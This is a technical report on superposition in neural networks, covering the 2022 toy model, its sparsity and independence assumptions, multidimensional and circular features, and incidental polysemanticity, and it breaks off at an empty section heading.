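# Challenges to the Sparse Linear Feature Assumptions Behind Toy Models of Superposition

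## What the toy models of superposition assume

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which people try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. The idea took its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that the networks stored extra features by letting them overlap.

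The networks were deliberately simple. Each artificial feature had a strength given by a single number, and occurred rarely and independently of the others. Researchers have since found representations in language models, and in small networks trained on more realistic data, that fit this description badly. They disagree about how much this weakens the general idea. The answer depends largely on which simplifications the 2022 argument needs and which were made for convenience.

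### Features, directions and neurons

When a network processes an input, each hidden unit in a layer outputs a number. Together, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per unit. For example, a language model layer with 1,000 units represents each word the model reads as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

The term "feature" is harder to define. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as a property of the input or some part of it (for instance, that a word is the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower"), but describes the notion as fuzzy. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, seemed too broad because it would include a mixture of "cat" and "car". The second was limited to what humans understand, which seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding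 network might discover an unnamed chemical structure. They loosely settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it was slightly circular.

Some neurons correspond to a single feature, such as the neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In large language models, single-feature neurons seem to be rare.

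One way around this is to look for directions in activation space instead of single units. The linear representation hypothesis, in its older form, holds that every feature has a direction w and that the layer's state h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which encode words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Directions are also easy for the next layer to use. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that has its own direction in a single step, while a feature encoded nonlinearly would take several layers to extract.

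A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, but for a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. Using these extra directions to represent features causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a trace of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. The mathematics of compressed sensing gives a reason to think this interference can be tolerable, because a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter list of mixtures if most of the numbers are zero.

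### The 2022 model, step by step

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented features for their toy models. An input is a list f of d numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When p is small, the features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much errors on it matter. In one main experiment, the importances fall off as 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on.

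The network first compresses the d numbers into m hidden ones, with m smaller than d, by computing h = Wf. The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. It then tries to rebuild the input as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and b is an adjustable offset for each feature. The same matrix W does the writing and the reading. Training changes W and b to minimise the squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. Written out for feature i, the reconstruction is

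f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is zero only if wᵢ is orthogonal to the direction of every other active feature.

For comparison, *Toy Models of Superposition* also trains the same network without the ReLU. The principal components of a set of points are the directions along which the points vary most, in order of variance, each at right angles to the ones before. If one plots people's height against their arm length, for example, the points lie close to a slanted line. That line is the first principal component, and a person's position along it gives a good estimate of both measurements. A network with m hidden units and no nonlinearity does best by keeping the top m principal components of its data and discarding the rest, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Data Statistics to Feature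 Geometry*. Independent features have no shared variation that would let one component capture several of them, so the linear network keeps only the m most important features, and superposition never lowers its loss.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the smallest case in which the ReLU changes the answer. There are two features, each either 0 or 1, each active with probability p independently of the other, and there is one hidden dimension. Put them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so that h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. With p = 0.05 there are four possibilities:

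| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The code fails only when both features are active. They then cancel, and the hidden state is the same as for an empty input. The expected error is 2p², or 0.005. The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess 0 for the second, which costs p, or 0.05. Sharing is ten times cheaper here, and it stays cheaper as long as p is below one half. (A smarter guess for the missing feature, its average value, brings the cost of dropping it down to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to one third.)

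The nonlinear decoder is essential. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of this code recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

### What training produced

Trained networks with two hidden dimensions learned to represent five features differently depending on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions spaced around a circle as a pentagon.

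Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference it causes. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference it produces on the others to zero, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative offset b also removes small positive interference, but it weakens the true signals a little. As the data become sparser, inputs with a single active feature account for a larger share of the loss.

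The switch between strategies is abrupt. For two features in one dimension, *Toy Models of Superposition* varied p and the relative importance of the second feature, trained ten networks at every setting, and mapped whether the second feature was ignored, stored in superposition, or given the dimension to itself. The map has sharp borders, like a phase diagram. A calculation of each strategy's loss confirmed that the best solution jumps from one strategy to another.

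They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and asked what share of a dimension each feature received. Their measure divides the squared length of a feature's vector by the summed squares of all the vectors' projections onto its direction, including its own. For vectors of length 1:

- In an antipodal pair, each feature projects fully onto the other, so each gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
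- In a triangle the directions are 120° apart and their dot products are −1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon the squared dot products with the other four features add up to 1.5, so each gets 1/2.5 = 2/5.

The trained networks' features clustered at these values and at a few others, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron in three dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and proves that the shares add up to at most m, so the hidden layer has a limited total to divide among features. In the paper's toy model, which has a different nonlinearity, the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, gives the least important none, and divides the rest among those in between.

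Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results of *Toy Models of Superposition* before its publication, though the Redwood group found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. Superposition also occurs in larger versions of the model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. At every width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Narrow networks left some features out, but this stopped past a critical width that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. The theory that Guo and colleagues fit to these results treats interference as random noise, without polygonal arrangements of features, and predicts the loss well.

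### Five assumptions, and how firmly the authors held them

Elhage and colleagues list three assumptions about their data: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and they differ in importance. Later work has challenged some of these assumptions, along with others that are implicit in how they sampled the data or in their choice of W. They wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but they expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure of the geometry, which struck them as almost "too elegant to be true".

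**Each feature is one direction.** The toy model cannot express anything else, since a feature there is one number multiplying one column of W. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that linearity "isn't a trivial claim" but predicts that it is widespread, and suggests that nonlinear storage schemes are too inefficient and too hard to learn to be common. The best test cited in the paper was added later, in a comment by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on the online version. Other researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and could read the board from its activations only with a nonlinear probe. Nanda found that a linear probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or the opponent's instead of black or white. This was a success for a prediction that the evidence had seemed to contradict. It also shows how flexible the hypothesis is, since a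 representation that looks nonlinear under one choice of features can be linear under another.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) refers readers to an appendix, "What about Multidimensional Features?", that never appeared. Co-author Chris Olah acknowledged this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He added that the paper's definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine linearly, and that only the second really mattered to him.

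**Features are sparse.** *Toy Models of Superposition* holds this assumption firmly and argues for it with examples. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The paper does not claim to know how sparse real features are, and it lists estimating real sparsity curves among its open questions. It gives every feature the same sparsity for practical reasons.

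**Features are independent.** *Toy Models of Superposition* commits to this assumption least. Independence is not in the list of three, but the main experiments assume it by drawing each feature separately. The results also depend on it. In the two-feature example, encoding the features in opposite directions adds a loss of twice the probability that both are active. If each is active with probability p, that loss is 2p² when they are independent but 2p when they always occur together, which would make this encoding worse than dropping a feature. The paper calls correlations essential for understanding superposition in the real world. It also reports training small networks on pairs and bundles of correlated features, which arranged themselves differently from independent ones, but describes these experiments as illustrations that are far from a full theory.

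**Interference is harmful noise.** In the 2022 loss calculations, interference only increases the loss, and the network limits it by spreading the directions apart and filtering with the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues call this the standard picture and argue that it is incomplete. It is nearly right for independent features, because the activity of one carries no information about another, so the assumption largely depends on independence. Elhage and colleagues did see that when correlated features could not be perpendicular, their networks placed them side by side, which made the interference between them positive. They reported this exception without revising the general account.

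**Polysemantic neurons come from capacity pressure**, meaning that features must share dimensions because there are more useful features than dimensions. The basic toy model cannot test this claim because rotating its hidden space doesn't change its behaviour, so its individual units have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore also studies a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. Polysemantic neurons began to appear when each feature was active on about a tenth of inputs, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was active on one input in a thousand.

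This shows that a shortage of neurons can produce polysemantic ones. Interpretability researchers would like to infer the reverse, that polysemantic neurons in a real network indicate a shortage, but that requires ruling out other causes. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls superposition only "one explanation". Scherlis and colleagues give another, in which two orthogonal features are rotated by 45° relative to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Poor training can also produce what looks like superposition. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a first sweep of the phase diagram showed as many as 82% of features sharing dimensions because training was incomplete, even though the network had 20 dimensions for 20 features.

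### Sparse autoencoders

The toy model matters well beyond toy networks because it led to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the one under study. The autoencoder takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, weighted by these strengths. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the classic version, penalises the total strength used. In effect, it runs the toy model backwards, from the compressed state to the presumed features, and inherits the toy model's assumptions. Each dictionary element is a single direction with a single strength, so a feature with several dimensions has to be spread over several elements. The objective does not represent which features tend to occur together. The penalty reflects the assumption that few features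 are active at once, and making the dictionary larger than the layer reflects the assumption that features outnumber dimensions.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, describe an early test in another online comment on the 2022 paper. They built artificial activations as sparse combinations of known directions, and a sparse autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. The result provides little evidence about whether the assumptions hold, since the data satisfied them by construction. On activations from a small language model the results were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had trained too briefly. By July 2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features on its language model Claude. Olah guessed that the model held at least a hundred times more, most of them too rare to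 find.

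## Definitions that let a feature have more than one dimension

In the 2022 toy model, a feature is a single number, which suits properties that are present to a greater or lesser degree. Many properties of text do not vary only by degree. Days of the week form a cycle, colours vary in both hue and lightness, and a word's position in a line can take over a hundred values that a model may need to tell apart. Since 2023, researchers have tried to define what it would mean for a network to represent such a property as a single multidimensional feature, and to determine whether superposition still works if it does.

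### Features arranged on a circle

Olah and his colleague Josh Batson took an early step in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), where they asked when a network would divide up a continuous property such as the orientation of a curve. Two neurons are enough to represent orientation, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. But researchers had found about ten neurons in image-recognition networks, each responding to curves within a certain range of orientations.

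They kept the 2022 network, with its ReLU on the output, and changed the data. Instead of independent features, they used a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a strength a, and the feature at angle φ takes the value

x_φ = a · cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ ℓπ/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network must distinguish angles. With ℓ = 1, each example activates all features within 90° of θ, which is half of them. With ℓ = 0.1, it activates only those within 9°, which is a twentieth of them.

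At ℓ = 1, two hidden dimensions are nearly enough for any number of features. Suppose the feature at angle φ has the direction (cos φ, sin φ), suitably scaled. The active features add up to a hidden state that points towards θ and has a length proportional to a. The readout for feature φ is a · cos(φ − θ), which is correct wherever it is positive, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The overlap between neighbouring directions helps reconstruct the features here, though it would cause interference if the features were independent. When ℓ is smaller, the target is a narrower bump than a cosine, and two dimensions cannot produce it for every strength a.

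At the smallest length scale, the network broke the circle into discrete pieces. Olah and Batson called this "emergent discretization" and suggested that it might be what people mean by features. They also described the results as "extremely preliminary" and had seen hints that this discretization was a failure of training. The experiment gives a reason to take continuous features seriously, but little evidence about which form features would take in a real network.

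### When several dimensions make one feature

A point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so a circular feature can always be described as two one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao et al., 2024) proposes a test for when this split is artificial. It defines a k-dimensional feature as a function that is active on some share of inputs and maps each of them to a point in a k-dimensional space. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

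One condition is that the feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent. A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud is always separable, because rotating it to align its long and short axes with the coordinates makes the coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example from language. They regard these as two features, even though the two numbers occur together, because neither gives any information about the other.

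The other condition is that the feature is a mixture, meaning it combines two sets of points that never occur together, at least one of which lies in a lower-dimensional slice of the space. An example is a one-hot code for a word's language, a list with one entry per language in which a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0. "French" and "German" never apply to the same word, so the code splits into separate features.

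A feature whose values are spread evenly around a unit circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are dependent, since a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. It is not a mixture either, because a straight line crosses the circle in at most two points, which have zero probability. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible.

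Their best-known examples are circles of weekdays and months that they found in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weekdays, however, sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. If the seven points are exact, a line through Monday and Tuesday holds two sevenths of the probability, and the other five days lie off the line. This is a mixture, so the strict definition makes the weekday circle reducible, along with any other feature in two or more dimensions that takes a finite number of values. If one adds a little noise, so that each day becomes a small cloud, no line holds any probability and the weekdays no longer count as a mixture, but neither does a slightly noisy one-hot code.

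Engels and colleagues soften the definition because real data are noisy and finite. They replace each condition with a score:

- The **separability index** is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation can achieve. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, so a score near zero means the feature is separable. In two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the information on a 40-by-40 grid at each.
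- The **ε-mixture index** is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin strip:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c set the direction and position of the strip, and ε sets its width relative to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. A high score means the feature is close to being a mixture.

The weekdays, treated as the corners of a heptagon, show what the mixture index adds. With ε = 0.1, the best strip across an evenly filled circle runs just inside the edge and contains about 22% of the points. The best strip across a heptagon contains two of the seven corners, or 29%. A one-hot code for seven languages spans six dimensions, and a flat slice through six of its seven points contains 86%. The heptagon scores close to the circle and far from the one-hot code, as one would hope.

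However, the indices can fail to distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from several features in superposition. The heptagon and the one-hot code both consist of seven equally likely values, and they score differently only because the heptagon has been squeezed into a plane. Superposition also squeezes features into planes. The 2022 toy network arranged five features as a pentagon, and at high sparsity they were rarely active together. If each had always occurred at the same strength, the indices could hardly have distinguished them from five values of one circular feature. Telling the two cases apart takes more evidence, such as whether neighbouring points have neighbouring meanings or whether intermediate inputs land between them. Engels and colleagues tested intermediate inputs with phrases such as "very early on Monday", and found that Mistral 7B's representations of these lay closer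 to the adjacent day.

Both indices also depend on the text that researchers feed to the model, since they measure how a feature's values are distributed, and they don't measure how the network uses the feature. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on use in a fixed task, such as adding days to a weekday. A subspace represents the relevant property if copying its contents from one prompt into another always produces the first prompt's answer. It is reducible if the network can process two perpendicular parts of it separately and add the results without changing the answer. Engels and colleagues chose the statistical definition because it lets a program search for features without hand-picked prompts, but they list as a limitation that it is not closely tied to the network's computation.

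### Two superposition hypotheses

With these definitions, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis and then propose a replacement. In this report's notation, with m hidden dimensions and hidden state h, the two versions compare as follows:

| | One-dimensional | Multidimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | h = Σ wᵢfᵢ | h = Σ Vᵢfᵢ |
| Each feature | One number fᵢ times a direction wᵢ | A short list of numbers fᵢ, irreducible, which a matrix Vᵢ maps into activation space |
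| Number of features | Far more than m, all sparse | Far more than m, all sparse |
| Overlap | Any two directions have a dot product of at most δ | Any unit vector in one feature's subspace has a dot product of at most δ with any in another's |
| Dependence | No condition | Any set of features is independent on the inputs where all of them are active |

The multidimensional hypothesis allows features with one or more dimensions, but it is stricter about independence. It requires features to be independent, whereas Engels and colleagues note that the one-dimensional version leaves the level of independence unknown. Under the one-dimensional hypothesis, the cosine and sine of a weekday can be two features that always occur together and depend on each other completely. The multidimensional hypothesis rules this out. Features whose values depend on each other have to be part of one larger feature,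 which gives researchers a rule for where one feature ends and the next begins.

The independence condition is narrower than the one in the 2022 toy model because it applies only to inputs on which the features are active together. The problem of correlated features therefore remains, since a feature for "cat" and a feature for "pet" could satisfy the condition while occurring together far more often than chance, as long as their strengths were independent whenever both were active.

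Features with more dimensions also take up more room. The number of directions with dot products of at most δ that fit into m dimensions grows like e^(Cmδ²), where C is a constant. Engels and colleagues prove that at least (1/k) · e^(Cmδ²/k²) subspaces of dimension k fit, with a different constant C. Their proof groups nearly perpendicular directions into bundles of k. For example, a million directions with dot products of at most 0.01 make 500,000 planes, but the overlap between two planes can reach about 0.02. Keeping the overlap to 0.01 requires directions with dot products of at most about 0.005, and far fewer of these fit.

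From this, Engels and colleagues infer that a network would use multidimensional features only where necessary and would compress them into as few dimensions as possible. The inference depends on how tight the bounds are. Their upper bound on the number of subspaces is barely lower for planes than for lines, and they acknowledge that the gap between the upper and lower bounds is exponentially large. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension.

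### What "linear" should mean

The title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* conflicts with the table above, because features in the multidimensional hypothesis still combine by addition, which mathematicians would call linear. In response to the paper, Olah separated the two claims in the 2022 definition in Anthropic's July 2024 update. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

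Olah dropped the requirement that features be one-dimensional and kept two others. **Composition as addition** means that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. **Intensity as scaling** means that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

Scaling requires each value of a feature, such as "Tuesday", to correspond to a ray from the origin (or from some fixed offset), with points further out representing a stronger presence of Tuesday. The circle of weekdays shrinks to a point as intensity falls to zero, so the full shape resembles a cone. Changing the meaning from Tuesday to Wednesday must change the angle. Engels and colleagues saw something similar in their data, where the largest principal component of a cluster usually tracked intensity and the circle appeared in the next two.

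Most of the older evidence is consistent with this change. Interpretability researchers often use linear probes to read properties from a model's activations, or add vectors to the activations to steer its behaviour. Each of these results concerns a single fixed meaning, which still has its own direction. Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. He would prefer to call the collection one feature when it is continuous, for instance if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

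Since the revised definition permits more shapes, it is harder to refute. But two kinds of finding would still count against it.

The first is a network that uses length to encode a value. Engels and colleagues illustrate their definition with a one-dimensional feature that places integers at equal distances along a line. Under intensity as scaling, where a vector's length gives only the strength of a feature, 3 and 6 on such a line would be the same thing at different strengths. Calling the feature "largeness" would fit the example to intensity as scaling, but only if the network treats the feature that way. A network that stored the first item of a list as a short vector and the second as a long vector in the same direction would violate intensity as scaling more clearly.

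The other is a failure of addition. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same dog, man and bite, so a plain sum of these three features is the same for both sentences. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the success of feature vectors is incomplete without an account of how networks combine them into relationships. A network could still use addition if it had separate features for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten", but it would need many more features.

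Olah expects multidimensional features to require little change to most interpretability work, but he thinks a failure of mathematical linearity would be far more serious. If linearity failed, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board". A layer's weights multiply the whole hidden state, and researchers can separately work out what the weights do to each feature only because the state is a sum of contributions from the features.

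Olah also considered a third requirement, that the next layer can recover a feature's intensity almost exactly with a linear readout. This follows from the other two when features are one-dimensional and nearly perpendicular, but not when a feature is a curve, because neighbouring points on a curve lie in nearly the same direction. If the curve represents days of the week, for example, a readout for Tuesday also responds to Monday. He wasn't sure how to formalise this requirement or whether it belonged in the definition.

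Even for one-dimensional features, linear readout takes more dimensions than nonlinear readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if k of d features are active at once, recovering them linearly takes at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(d/k) dimensions, and that about k² log d are enough. Compressed sensing, which allows a nonlinear decoder, needs only about k log(d/k). For 50 active features, the lower bound for linear readout is roughly 13 times larger than this, ignoring constants. The number of features that fit still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

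### Why a curve should bend through many dimensions

A position in a line of text has one degree of freedom, and a day of the year can be represented on a circle. But the curves that researchers find in language models tend to twist through more dimensions than this, and several theories now explain why. Olah warned in 2024 that when a feature looks tidy in its first few principal components, the remaining components may not be noise.

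Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from a formula close to Olah's definition, in which a layer's state is a sum of terms ρ·v, one per feature. Here ρ is the feature's intensity and v is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. An on/off feature has one value, a hierarchical one has values on a tree, and a continuous one has values on an interval or a circle. If the map from values to directions is continuous and gives each value its own direction, the directions form a feature manifold with the same topology as the values. An interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a loop, but either can bend in any way.

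They propose that the curve bends because this lets the next layer read off more with a single weighted sum. Take a quantity z between 0 and 1. A short arc in a plane is enough to read off z itself, with one coordinate proportional to z and another that keeps the vector's length at 1. But if the next layer needs a unit that responds most strongly at z = 0.5, the curve can include a coordinate proportional to z², so that the layer can compute z − z², which peaks there. Making every polynomial of degree p available in this way takes p + 2 dimensions.

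Modell and colleagues also ask what distance along such a curve means. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is approximately −2g′(0) · d². Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step in the feature. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for whole paths, so length along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature however much the curve twists. The straight-line distance between two distant points may not be proportional to their distance in the feature.

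The theory doesn't specify which distance a network uses, which makes it easier to fit to data. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found that calendar distance did not fit. A logarithmic scale that stretches recent years did fit, but they chose it after seeing the first result. They also plotted the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that both bend into the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot had hidden.

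A feature may also curve because the model has to tell many values apart. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, decides when to break a line of text, which requires tracking up to about 150 character positions. Placing these along a single ray would either give position 150 an enormous length or put neighbouring positions too close together to distinguish. Networks of this kind also rescale their activations between layers, which preserves mostly their direction. Seen from the origin, the points on a straight line span at most 180°, or 1.2° per position. Giving each position its own dimension would waste dimensions and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, cope badly with noise in the count. A curve that winds through a few dimensions can keep all its points at a similar distance from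 the origin and still separate neighbours.

Extra dimensions also let the model compare the current position i with the line width w, which it must do to detect whether a line is nearly full. If each were a single number, their product i · w would keep rising as i grew. With curves, the model can rotate one onto the other so that their dot product peaks when i is slightly smaller than w.

Gurnee and colleagues use a simplified case to show what shape to expect. Suppose that 150 points on a circle should each be similar to their neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the top five principal components, and if the neighbourhoods are narrow, the similarity of two points an angle Δ apart is close to

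(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5

This equals 1 at Δ = 0 and falls to zero at 72°, as intended. It then drops to about −0.25 near 105° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues call these unwanted swings ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing. The curve goes around once in one plane and twice in another, which gives it ripples. They got the same pattern from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions the curve resembled the seam of a baseball.

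Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, but they take the desired pattern of similarities as given. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws on results by Karkada and colleagues to attribute curved representations to symmetries in the statistics of the training data, which may be the source of the pattern. For example, if how often two months occur in the same text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, then moving every month forward by one leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. The principal components of any such table are sines and cosines.

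The two accounts use the same mathematics but have different implications for superposition. For Gurnee and colleagues, the curve is a family of discrete features packed into too few dimensions to be perpendicular, and the ringing is interference between them. A few more dimensions would not remove the ringing, and in their simulation extra dimensions increased it. It would disappear only if the network had enough dimensions to make the features perpendicular. If the curve instead comes from co-occurrence, a network with more than enough dimensions should still arrange the months in a circle.

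## Polysemantic neurons in networks with room to spare

Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to capacity pressure, which implies that a layer with at least one neuron per feature should end up with one feature on each neuron. Several small networks have polysemantic neurons despite having enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Features that land on the same neuron

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this effect incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). They attribute it to a network's random initial weights and the way training amplifies them, even though equally good solutions without shared neurons exist. A preliminary post by members of the same team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the derivation and experiments.

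Their network is the 2022 toy model without the offsets b, so f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf). They gave it at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d) and trained it on inputs that each contain exactly one feature at strength 1. They also added an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty gives individual neurons a meaning that they lack in the basic toy model, because it is smaller when a feature is concentrated on one neuron than when it is spread over several. For a feature vector of length 1, the penalty is λ if the vector uses a single neuron and 10λ if it is spread evenly over 100.

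Because only one feature is active at a time, the hidden state is simply that feature's direction wᵢ, and the total loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ]

The network can reconstruct every input by giving each feature its own neuron. It can do just as well, with the same penalty, by putting two features on one neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1.

Up to a constant factor, gradient descent changes each feature's weights according to

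dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

The post describes the three terms as forces. Feature benefit, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ, lengthens wᵢ until its length is 1. Interference pushes wᵢ away from any other feature direction that lies within 90° of it. Regularization pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ.

Feature benefit is proportional to the size of a weight and regularization is not, so large weights grow while small ones shrink. Leaving interference aside, the dividing line is

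θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

With λ = 0.001, for example, the threshold is 0.01 when ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.9, and 0.1 when ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.99. As the vector approaches full length, the threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one is left. The post calls this a winner-take-all dynamic. It predicts that the number of neurons a feature uses falls as 1/(λt)² with training time t and reaches one when t is around 1/λ. The remaining neuron is most likely the one that happened to have the largest weight for that feature at the start.

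### Counting the collisions

Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Early in training, interference does little to separate them, because each feature is still spread over many neurons and the overlaps between random directions are small. Interference matters once both features have concentrated on the same neuron, and the signs of their weights then determine whether both stay there.

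If the signs are the same, the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ is positive and interference shrinks both weights, the smaller one proportionally faster. One or both soon drop to zero. The post calls this a malign collision. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative, the ReLU clips it to zero, and no force separates the two features. This is a benign collision, and it leaves a polysemantic neuron. (It is benign for the loss, though not for anyone trying to interpret the neuron.)

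Half of all collisions should be benign, which gives the expected number of polysemantic neurons:

d(d − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ d²/4m

With 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. The expected number falls below one only at around 16,000 neurons. The estimate is rough, partly because it ignores features that lose a malign collision, settle on another neuron and collide again there.

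The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant ¼ was fairly accurate. Each polysemantic neuron holds two features, so the fraction of features that share a neuron is about d/2m. This is half of them when m = d but only 3% at 4,096 neurons. Incidental polysemanticity is therefore common in layers that are barely wide enough, and rare but still present in much wider ones.

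Adding width is therefore a poor remedy. In a toy model without preferred axes, feature directions stop overlapping once there are as many dimensions as features, but here it takes on the order of d² neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses the same scale in its proof that a training method for sparse autoencoders recovers the true features. One step of the proof uses at least n² neurons for n features, so that each feature starts with a neuron aligned much more closely with it than with any other feature. Since incidental polysemanticity depends on the path training takes, the post suggests changing that path instead. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and resume training, in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the two features.

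The post acknowledges that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds a second cause, noise in the neurons. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, when several features start on the same neuron by chance, either a sparsity-inducing penalty or noise can preserve that arrangement.

### What happens when features occur together

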